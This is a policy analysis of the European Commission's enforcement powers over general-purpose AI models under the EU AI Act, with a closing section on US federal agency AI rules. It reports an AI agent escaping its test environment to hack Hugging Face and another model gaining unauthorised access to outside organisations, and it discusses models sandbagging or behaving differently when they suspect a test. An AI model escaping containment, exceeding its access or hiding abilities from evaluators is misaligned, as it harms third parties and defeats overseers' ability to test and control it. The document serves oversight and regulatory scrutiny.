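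Article 53 gives every provider duties on documentation, copyright and training content, and Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must itself evaluate the model (including through adversarial testing), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders.

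Providers that signed the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice must also send the AI Office a model report, which explains what risks they found and why they consider those risks acceptable. The report is due by the time the provider places the model on the market. It can arrive up to 15 working days late if the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith and the provider promptly sends an interim report. If a provider launched a model on Monday 1 March 2027, the AI Office might not receive the full report until 22 March.

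The Code doesn't let the AI Office delay a release while it reads the model report, or because it finds the reasoning weak. If officials disagreed with the developer, they could ask questions, and the Commission could then use its formal powers. Meta has not signed the Code, so it owes no model report, but it has the same duties under Article 55 and must show in some other way that it complies. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that, under the Commission's guidelines, such companies should expect more requests for information.

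No article of the EU AI Act requires a developer to wait for the result of a Commission evaluation before releasing a model, though the Commission may well try to examine a model early. Some press coverage suggests stricter rules. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) says the Commission can demand an evaluation before a model's release in the region.

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool of choice, and keeps its formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not enough.

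### Demanding information

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that a provider must keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines (European Commission, *Article 91*). The provider must answer, and it is still responsible for anything false or missing if its lawyers answer for it.

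This power could make the Commission less dependent on what developers choose to publish. For example, the Commission could ask Anthropic for the evidence that the company redacted from METR's reviews. But it still has to know what to ask about, and few outsiders would have thought to ask whether Anthropic's filters against biological weapons misuse were running on contractors' chats.

Article 89 lets companies that build on a model complain to the AI Office about its provider. The CV-sorting firm could do this if it found that its language model's provider was withholding safety documentation, but it might worry about losing access to the model or paying more for it. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential by default. The final rules protect business secrets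 and other confidential information, but they don't mention complainants' identities.

### Testing the model

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can do this when the information it has collected isn't enough to tell whether the provider complies, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The article also allows the Commission to use independent experts and to request access to the model, including its source code.

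The Commission set out the details in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. Evaluators may get access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the infrastructure that runs it, along with any access that the provider's employees have. They may also inspect and modify the model's internal state while they use it. The Commission can make the provider switch off logs of what the evaluators do, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable. A provider that could watch the tests might adapt the model to pass them.

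BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected to much of this when the Commission consulted on a draft. It argued that weights are a prime target for spies and criminals, and that regulators could learn enough through controlled access on the developer's terms. It pointed out that even the Code of Practice doesn't require signatories to give evaluators the weights. It also warned that without logs, a provider couldn't check whether evaluators had used their access only for the stated purpose.

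Uuk, who heads European policy at the non-profit Future of Life Institute, disagreed, arguing that evaluators who can only send a model questions and read its answers may miss risks that are visible inside it. The Commission kept the broad access but required it to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The security objection is serious because nobody can recall stolen weights. Having evaluators work on the provider's premises would reduce the danger, and the regulation allows this but does not require it.

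The evaluators may also not be independent enough. The Commission must consider an expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, whereas the European Medicines Agency considers its experts' employment in industry over the previous three years. Uuk accepted that stricter rules would be hard to apply at first because so few people are qualified. The experts must declare their interests, which the draft didn't require, and providers can object to experts they consider unsuitable.

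The AI Office's small evaluation team can probably examine only a few models in depth at a time, even with outside help. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

### Requesting changes or a withdrawal

If the Commission decides that a provider should act, it uses Article 93. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request a provider to do three things "where necessary and appropriate":

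- comply with Articles 53 and 54, on matters such as documentation and copyright
- mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it

The list doesn't mention Article 55, so the Commission can fine a provider for skipping its risk assessment but can't use the first item to request one. The Commission can request better safeguards under the second item only after evaluating the model, while the third item has no such condition. Read literally, the list requires more evidence for requesting a better filter than for requesting the model's complete withdrawal. But EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so in practice the Commission would have to explain why a milder measure wouldn't be enough.

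Withdrawing a model could affect many companies besides its developer. The CV firm and everyone else who had built on that model would have to move their programs to another one and retest them. This gives the Commission a good reason to try other remedies first.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider. If a new model gave novices usable help with a biological weapon, for example, its developer might offer in that dialogue to add a filter and have outside experts try to get past it. Under Article 93(3), the Commission could make that offer binding and declare that it had no further grounds for action.

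Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies can settle an investigation by changing their behaviour, without being found to have broken the law. He thinks early commitments could produce results without years of litigation, as long as they are more than vague assurances. The Commission could reopen proceedings if the developer broke its commitment or the filter didn't work.

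### Whether a provider can refuse

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, even though Article 93 itself doesn't say that the provider must comply. Articles 91 and 92 also refer to requests, but each adds that the provider "shall" supply the information or access.

The Act's recitals support this reading. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces one which says that the duties of model providers should be "enforceable" through requests, including requests to withdraw or recall a model. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't create a power that its articles lack.

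Christoph writes that the AI Office can "require" a provider to withdraw a model, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini writes that the office can "require" corrective measures and only "request" a withdrawal. The Commission's own page on its powers makes a similar distinction. Article 93 doesn't support that distinction, because it uses "request" for all three kinds of measure and Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for refusing any of them.

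Under the text of the Act, the Commission can fine a developer for refusing to comply, but it can't remove the model if the developer pays the fine and keeps supplying it. When a company ignores a national authority's order about an AI system, Article 79 requires the authority to ban, withdraw or recall the system itself. Article 93 contains no equivalent step for models. National authorities can't step in either, because the Commission alone enforces the rules for models, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act* explains.

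The implementing regulation appears to go further. Article 5(3) lets the Commission "order" interim measures before it opens proceedings, including preventing a model from being made available on the market. The Commission must first find that the provider appears to have broken the Act, and that the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (PPC Land, 2026) describes this as a power to pull a model off the market before any formal finding. If this power is valid, it is the closest the Commission has to a veto over a model.

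CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argues that the Commission's power to take interim measures against general-purpose AI models isn't valid. It says EU law allows interim measures only against AI systems, and that the Commission can't use an implementing regulation to give itself a power that the Act doesn't contain. Uuk supports the power because failures in a model can spread quickly to the companies and people who use it, and because EU law takes a precautionary approach to serious risks.

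Uuk gives good reasons for wanting such a power, but that doesn't mean Parliament and the Council granted it. The two articles that authorise the implementing regulation cover only detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. CCIA Europe's members have an obvious interest in the outcome. Its legal argument still looks stronger, though only the EU's courts can settle the matter.

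Even if the courts upheld the power, it would have gaps. The Commission can't use it after opening proceedings, a limit that Uuk had asked the Commission to drop. The power also doesn't cover a dangerous model whose provider seems to have complied with the Act. Article 101 doesn't list disobeying an interim measure as a ground for a fine, so a provider might contest the fine as well as the order.

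The Commission has a more reliable option when a developer sells its own chatbot, because the AI Office could restrict the chatbot as an AI system. The developer might still supply the underlying model to other companies. This option wouldn't work against a developer that only publishes its model's weights.

### Hearings, fines and courts

Article 94 gives model providers the same procedural rights as companies facing measures under EU product law, including the 10 working days to comment that providers of AI systems normally get. In urgent cases, the Commission can act first and hear the company afterwards. CCIA Europe complained that the interim measures provision doesn't mention a right to be heard, but providers could presumably rely on Article 94 for that right.

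Before it fines a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The draft had allowed 14, and CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks. The reply can't exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. BSA objected that the provider has no right to an oral hearing, which is standard in competition cases. The Commission generally has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

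Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for providers with a turnover above €500 million. The same maximum applies to all four grounds for a fine: breaking the relevant rules, failing to give correct information, refusing a requested measure and refusing access for an evaluation.

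Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for withholding information or access. This doesn't match Article 101. The figure resembles one in Article 99, which covers misleading information given to national authorities and notified bodies, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows. The difference is large for a big developer:

| | Turnover of €200 million | Turnover of €40 billion |
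| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% of turnover | €6 million | €1.2 billion |
| Maximum fine under Article 101 | €15 million | €1.2 billion |
| Christoph's maximum for withholding information or access | €7.5 million | €400 million |

A lower maximum fine for withholding evidence would also have given developers a reason to hide serious breaches. The larger company could have risked a fine of up to €400 million by withholding evidence of a breach that carried a fine of up to €1.2 billion. Article 101 sets the same maximum for both. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that blocking an evaluation or giving misleading answers "is finable on its own".

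Article 101 is harsher on small developers than the rules for AI systems are, because it sets no lower maximum fine for small companies. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could in theory face a fine of €15 million. The Commission must keep the fine proportionate and take account of any commitments the provider made under Article 93(3) or in a code of practice.

For a large developer, the maximum fine is about 11 days' revenue. If a company with a turnover of €40 billion earned €4 billion a year in the EU from one model, it would lose more revenue by withdrawing the model for four months than it would pay in the largest possible fine. It might decide to pay the fine and keep the model on the market, although it would also have to consider its reputation and the chance of another fine if it refused a second request.

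Daily penalties would put more pressure on a company that kept refusing to comply. The AI Office can impose them for the AI systems it supervises, but the rules for models are unclear. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" without specifying when the Commission can impose them or how large they can be. Uuk asked the Commission to specify both in the implementing regulation. The final text sets time limits for these payments but doesn't specify when they can be imposed or how large they can be.

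A provider can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to review a fine. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase it, so an appeal carries some risk. A provider could also ask the EU's courts to annul an interim measure. The measure would normally stay in force during the case unless a court suspended it.

### Research, testing and internal use

The Commission's powers are least certain before a release, when stopping a model would do the most good. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act as amended, including two research exemptions in Article 2. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

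Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made the second exemption controversial. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers think such testing falls outside the Act. The think tank cep also reads Article 2(8) as excluding it, and asks in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* whether the gap is deliberate. The AI Office is nevertheless investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

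Some arguments support the Commission's position. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use, which would be strange if the Act never applied to development. Under Article 52, providers are also expected to notify the Commission about models they are still training. The exemption covers only the period before release, so it wouldn't protect a company running further tests on a model already on sale.

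The exception for real-world testing is of limited help to the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that breaks out of a simulation hardly fits that description. A court could reconcile the articles by holding that Article 55 applies to development only after a model's first release. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that some lawmakers and legal experts have instead raised the possibility of updating the Act.

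A related dispute is whether the Act covers models that a developer uses internally without releasing them. A company might let an unreleased model write its software or run its experiments for months. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act applies to such use unless the company developed and deployed the model solely for scientific research, but it calls the matter an "open question".

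The Act's text doesn't make clear whether it covers models that a developer uses only internally. A company can put an AI system into service by using it itself, but the definition refers to use in the EU, and many of the leading developers do most of their work in California. According to a recital, the duties for models shouldn't apply when a model is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer would have trouble relying on that recital if its unreleased model wrote the code for a product on sale in Europe, but would have a better case if it used the model only for experiments.

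The exemption may protect large companies more than university researchers. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points out that researchers often publish their models and code with their papers on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Publishing can bring that work within the Act. A university group that shares a small model could therefore have duties that a company privately testing a much more capable model does not.

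### Models released before August 2025

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as Wilson Sonsini notes. Until then, the Commission can't fine them for failing to carry out the duties in Articles 53 to 55 for those models.

By December 2026 this delay matters little for the most capable models, because their developers released them later. It matters more for older models that people can still download, such as Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta published in July 2024. A company that significantly changes such a model may become the provider of a new one, and its duties would apply at once. But the CV firm wouldn't normally become a model provider by training an older model a little further on job applications.

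### Evaluating models that suspect a test

The Commission also needs evaluations it can trust. Under Article 93, it can request better safeguards only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. If a model behaved well because it detected signs of a test, the Commission could lack the evidence to make that request.

This is a practical problem because advanced models sometimes generate remarks that they might be in a test. Such remarks don't show that a model behaves better because it might be in a test, but they make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Uuk asked for longer evaluations of models with systemic risk, partly because evaluators may need more sophisticated techniques to account for this problem. The final regulation sets no minimum length for an evaluation.

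A model might also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Uuk cites METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR warned that its tests were not robust to sandbagging and that it had limited information about the model. If a model helps an evaluator plan a biological attack, the Commission learns that the model is able and willing to do so. If the model fails or refuses, the Commission may not know whether the model lacked the knowledge, had good safeguards or was hiding its abilities. An evaluation can therefore justify a request for action more easily than it can show that no action is needed.

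Reading the model's written reasoning may help, but it is difficult at scale. After the Hugging Face incident, cep noted that OpenAI's staff found their first useful clues in data from the company's infrastructure, not in the model's reasoning. cep researcher Küsters argues that finding a warning sign after an incident is much easier than using it to raise an alarm beforehand. A phrase that looks suspicious in hindsight may appear in millions of harmless records.

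The disputed access to a model's internals could make evaluations more reliable. With the weights, evaluators can look for internal signs that the model recognises a test and try to suppress them to see whether its behaviour changes. BSA wanted the Commission to let evaluators inspect the model's internal state but not modify it, which would have ruled out suppressing those signs. Uuk also asked for explicit access to versions of a model without its safeguards, since a filter can conceal a dangerous ability that someone might later unlock. The final regulation doesn't mention such versions, but it forbids technical constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation, and the Commission could argue that a filter is one.

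## How the Commission has used its powers since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026. In the four months that followed, it publicly used only the mildest of them, the request for information. It sent requests to more than 30 companies in August and later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into other organisations' systems. By early December it was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against both companies.

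### Dialogue before August 2026

In the year before its powers began, the AI Office could only ask model providers to cooperate. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes supervision in that year as "very cooperative". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, so this is the companies' view.

Some companies cooperated more than others. EU officials wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose release the company had limited, because they worried about the cyberattacks it might make possible. OpenAI, meanwhile, approached the Commission and offered access to a new model. At a briefing reported by KFGO, an American radio station, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said talks with Anthropic were going well but had not reached a stage where he could speculate about access.

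IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic turned down a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The invitation reportedly came at short notice. Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August.

*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* cites Pisonero Hernández as saying that Anthropic did offer ENISA access to the model. But ENISA only supports the Commission on cybersecurity and doesn't enforce the AI Act. In late July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some advanced models, including Mythos. The Commission had promised a blueprint for "structured access" to such models.

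The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered access to its model, but the Commission had not decided who would examine it. ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's digital department were all candidates.

### The incidents of July 2026

OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, and days later Anthropic disclosed its models' unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

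Officials quoted in Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the hacks before they told the public. One official said on 31 July that the companies would supply more information and that the Commission would then see whether it needed to "follow up more formally".

Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, gave a different account of the OpenAI incident. "We learned of it from a corporate blog," he said, according to The Next Web. Both accounts can be true if Benifei was speaking for Parliament and the Commission hadn't passed the news on. The early notice was useful, but the Commission could not yet compel either company to act.

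### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. These requests were the first use of Article 91. Mätzler notes that each was titled "Simple request for information", although the questions were fairly complex.

News reports disagree about who received which questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, writes that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received questions about safety, security and how they train their models. But in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, while the safety questions went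 to only some developers of the most advanced models.

Mätzler's account supports Virkkunen's. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. The figure of 30 therefore probably covers all the recipients, and far fewer companies had to answer questions about safety.

The safety questions covered how developers protect their models from theft by people or by AI, and how much access they give to outside evaluators. The Commission also asked what developers do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the way models are used after release.

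The Commission sent the copyright questions to companies that had not published the required summary of their training content or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The summary had been required for a year, but Euractiv had found that many developers gave only sketchy information or none. In these cases the Commission used its formal power after dialogue failed.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of advanced models received no safety request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. Using dialogue instead of requests saves work for a small office and rewards companies for cooperating, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company without a request has satisfied the Commission or is still negotiating with it. The Commission has not named any of the companies that received requests.

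Companies have to answer the Commission's requests, but the first request poses little immediate risk to them. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and a company that ignores the second risks a fine. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* describes them as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

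### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

It is less clear when the Commission first sent formal questions about the July incidents. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. Five days later, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to both companies because the documents they had voluntarily supplied were, in its view, insufficient.

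Virkkunen's speeches don't settle the date. According to Constantin, she told the AI Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was security, including whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape. In Dublin on 14 October, she listed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. She had described the same subjects in August, so she was probably referring to the August requests both times.

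The Commission may have left OpenAI and Anthropic out of the August safety requests because it was already talking to them about the incidents, then sent formal requests when their voluntary documents fell short. This explanation fits all of these reports, but both companies may also have received the August questions. Neither immediately answered when Euractiv asked.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, according to Uuk's summary of a report by the news outlet Rapporteur. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. Bloomberg describes the October requests in similar terms, so the two reports may partly concern the same questions.

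The Commission also asked about reports that new advanced models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This matters beyond the July incidents because a developer that can't follow what its model is doing may not know it has an incident to report until an outsider notices the damage.

The most likely order of events is as follows:

| Date | What the Commission did | Power it used |
| --- | --- | --- |
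| August 2025 to July 2026 | Held talks and asked for documents and access | None, so companies could refuse |
| 24 August 2026 | Sent requests to more than 30 companies | Article 91 |
| By 9 October | Sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents | Article 91 |
| November | Asked both companies for further details | Presumably Article 91 |
| December 2026 or January 2027 | May open formal proceedings against both | The procedure that can lead to a fine under Article 101 |

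### Possible formal proceedings

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the report, whose unnamed sources said proceedings could open in December but might slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

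Opening proceedings would not take any model off the market. Under the implementing regulation (*Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy), proceedings may end in a fine. Opening them would end the Commission's disputed power to order interim measures, so if officials thought either company's testing was still dangerous, they would have a reason to decide on such measures first.

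The case would also test how far the AI Act's research exemption reaches, since both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told an interviewer the Act "covers the whole life cycle" of these models. The companies might also argue that the Commission can't fine them for what they did before it had the power to do so, although the duties already applied.

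By 6 December there were no public reports of a measure under Article 93, a fine on a model provider or the withdrawal of a model under the Act. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information", which suggests that it had not begun a formal evaluation of either company's models under Article 92. If so, it had not yet used its power to demand access to Mythos.

### Whether the companies have changed their practices

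In its November questions, the Commission assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic changed something after the incidents. The companies' replies may explain what changed, but the Commission has not described those replies. They will also be the companies' own accounts, so someone would still have to check them.

Even if the replies list new safeguards, it will be hard to show that the Commission caused them. Both companies had been embarrassed worldwide, and The Next Web reports that within days of OpenAI's disclosure, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down. A company might well have tightened its testing for these reasons alone.

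Anthropic's offer to ENISA is easier to link to the EU, because EU officials had been publicly pressing for access to Mythos. But Anthropic made the offer before the Commission had any formal power over it. The political pressure may have helped prompt the offer, and so may the prospect of compulsory access in August.

### Why the Commission has not gone further

The simplest explanation for the lack of fines is that the Commission had held its powers for only 18 weeks by 6 December, and the companies needed some of that time to respond.

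Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the absence of an evaluation, because an evaluation doesn't require proof of a breach. But the detailed rules for evaluations took effect only on 10 August, so the AI Office would have had to act quickly.

The Commission's preference for informal "technical compliance dialogues" also slows escalation. This approach is sensible for documentation and copyright, where a company can correct a mistake without much harm to anyone, but less so after a serious incident, because the company can keep testing and releasing models while it negotiates. The AI Office seems to recognise this limit, since it decided to seek formal answers after finding the voluntary documents insufficient.

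Staff shortages are another likely cause. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen said in a reply to a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The safety unit may be the one that Stan put at 36 staff in late July.

Five members of the European Parliament from several political groups had already warned the Commission in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, describes 38 additional people joining the office as enforcement began, but Soares says these posts were still only proposed. If Soares is right, the office has had to read replies from more than 30 companies and prepare its first cases without most of the extra staff.

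The Commission has outside help from the scientific panel, which it appointed in June for a two-year term (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models. The whistleblower tool may matter most for safety, because a developer's employees could tell the Commission what to ask about.

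Politics may also have played a part. McNeil notes that Europe depends heavily on American software and that large EU fines on American technology companies have irritated President Trump. But the EU fined such companies billions of euros in the week before its AI powers began, so fear of the US government is unlikely to be the only reason for the Commission's caution, especially since the legal basis for this case is in doubt.

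### Calls for tougher enforcement

In July, before the Commission had the power to escalate, think tanks, members of the European Parliament and dozens of AI experts urged the AI Office in an open letter to use its powers actively as soon as concerns arose, The Next Web reports. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the non-profit SaferAI, said "we got lucky this time" about the OpenAI incident.

In November, Uuk summarised a second open letter, this one to the European Council, where the heads of the EU's national governments meet. Three think tanks and campaign groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote the letter. Two members of the European Parliament joined them, as did researchers including Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook. They want the Commission to follow its requests for information by using its full powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from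 the market.

The letter also asks the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers tell it, for example about the computing power they use and their test results. This may be the more urgent of the two demands, because many of the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations, and a request for information produces more of these declarations. Until the AI Office can check them, it will struggle to show that a stronger measure is justified or to defend one in court.

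The letter's account of the summer's incidents is less careful. According to Uuk's summary, it states that AI systems attacked European IT systems in incidents where developers lost control. Yet in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic where the incidents had affected the EU. The answer matters legally as well as politically, because a company could argue that the EU has no jurisdiction over a test run in California with victims outside Europe.

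A reasonable argument for waiting is that the Commission could lose a weak case against two of the world's best-funded AI companies. The EU's courts might then confirm that the Act doesn't cover testing before release. If they did, developers would know they could ignore the AI Office at the stage when it could prevent the most harm. A stronger case would be worth a few more weeks spent on the companies' replies, unless another incident happened in the meantime.

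MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that leading companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, want industry to lead on safety standards and want more coordination on the pace of development. Developers know a great deal about how to contain their own models, so regulators would be foolish to write standards without them. But if industry led the work, Anthropic would help set the standards for the kind of testing the Commission is questioning it about.

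Others think enforcement alone is too narrow a response. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who monitors the Act's rollout for the European Parliament, told The Next Web that Europe also lacks the capital for its own alternatives to American and Chinese models. Virkkunen has argued that incidents like the one at Hugging Face are often international and likely to happen again, and the Commission is pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. After Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global AI governance with American legislators, but said it would take time.

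## How laws and contracts make the NIST and ISO frameworks binding

Neither NIST nor ISO/IEC can punish a company for ignoring its framework, but a legislature or a customer can reward companies that follow it or penalize those that don't. A state can shield a company from liability if it follows the AI RMF, and a large customer can refuse to buy from a supplier that lacks an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Most of these arrangements are American, and lawmakers have already repealed or weakened some.

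### Federal agencies' own use of AI

The US government has binding rules for the AI it uses itself. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set them out in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), issued by its director, Russell Vought. The rules don't cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow the risk management practices.

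Those practices apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Vought lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, forecasting crime and screening applicants for federal jobs. If a federal agency relied on the CV-sorting program to choose whom to interview, it would have to:

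- test the program before using it
- assess its likely impact, including on civil rights
- monitor it for harm and for changes in performance
- train the staff who use it
- ensure suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- offer rejected applicants a human review and an appeal, when appropriate
- give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate

The AI RMF recommends most of these practices too, but M-25-21 doesn't mention NIST or its framework, so an agency can't comply just by following the AI RMF. The practices developed from OMB's 2024 memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which M-25-21 replaced. The earlier memo also encouraged agencies to draw on the AI RMF.

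Under M-25-21, someone in the agency who didn't work on the system reviews the impact assessment, and then an official signs to accept the risk. M-25-21 sets no pass mark, so the official could accept the risk of the CV program even if it selected women at only 0.70 times the rate of men.

But M-25-21, unlike the AI RMF, requires agencies to safely stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply or whose risks they can't properly reduce. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the practices. The agency itself decides whether it complies, although OMB can ask for its records. A decision to stop ends only that agency's use, so the CV firm could keep selling the program to everyone else.

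The memo also gives agencies several ways to keep a system without following all the practices. An agency can document why a listed use isn't high-impact, or run a pilot of limited size and length. Its chief AI officer can also waive a requirement by finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

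Agencies could easily avoid the requirements for high-impact AI by reclassifying their hiring software. In August, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably isn't high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). An agency could therefore argue that the CV program only supported its recruiters, even if they rarely looked past the first 50 names.

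### What agencies did at the April deadline

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies how they had complied. Some had stopped using AI systems, while others had changed how they classified them:

| Agency | What it did |
| --- | --- |
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on the practices for 90 high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
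| Labor | Paused or ended every use that fell short, without saying how many |
| State | Listed one former pilot as retired, although a spokesperson said it had decommissioned nothing |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short; had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact use |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; had another in use that didn't yet meet every requirement |
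| Energy | Reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot tools as not high-impact |

The deadline evidently ended some uses of AI. Reclassifying a system isn't necessarily evasion, since an office assistant such as Copilot is seldom used to decide anyone's rights. The Environmental Protection Agency's other system is harder to excuse, because on a strict reading of the memo, the agency should have stopped using it or obtained a waiver.

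Five departments neither answered FedScoop nor posted an updated list: Transportation, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security and NIST's own parent department, Commerce.

Agencies had rarely used waivers. FedScoop describes one that let the Department of Energy skip the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department didn't classify the tool as high-impact, so the waiver was probably unnecessary. The National Archives plans to grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

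By contrast, a revised Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its AI rules, including its ban on improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said in Wilkinson's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). He objected that waivers don't require independent review and that the department needn't disclose them to Congress or the public.

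A waiver must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so the officer should have to report any waiver of the practices in M-25-21. But M-25-21 does not ban large-scale monitoring, so if the department waived its own ban, the public might never learn of it.

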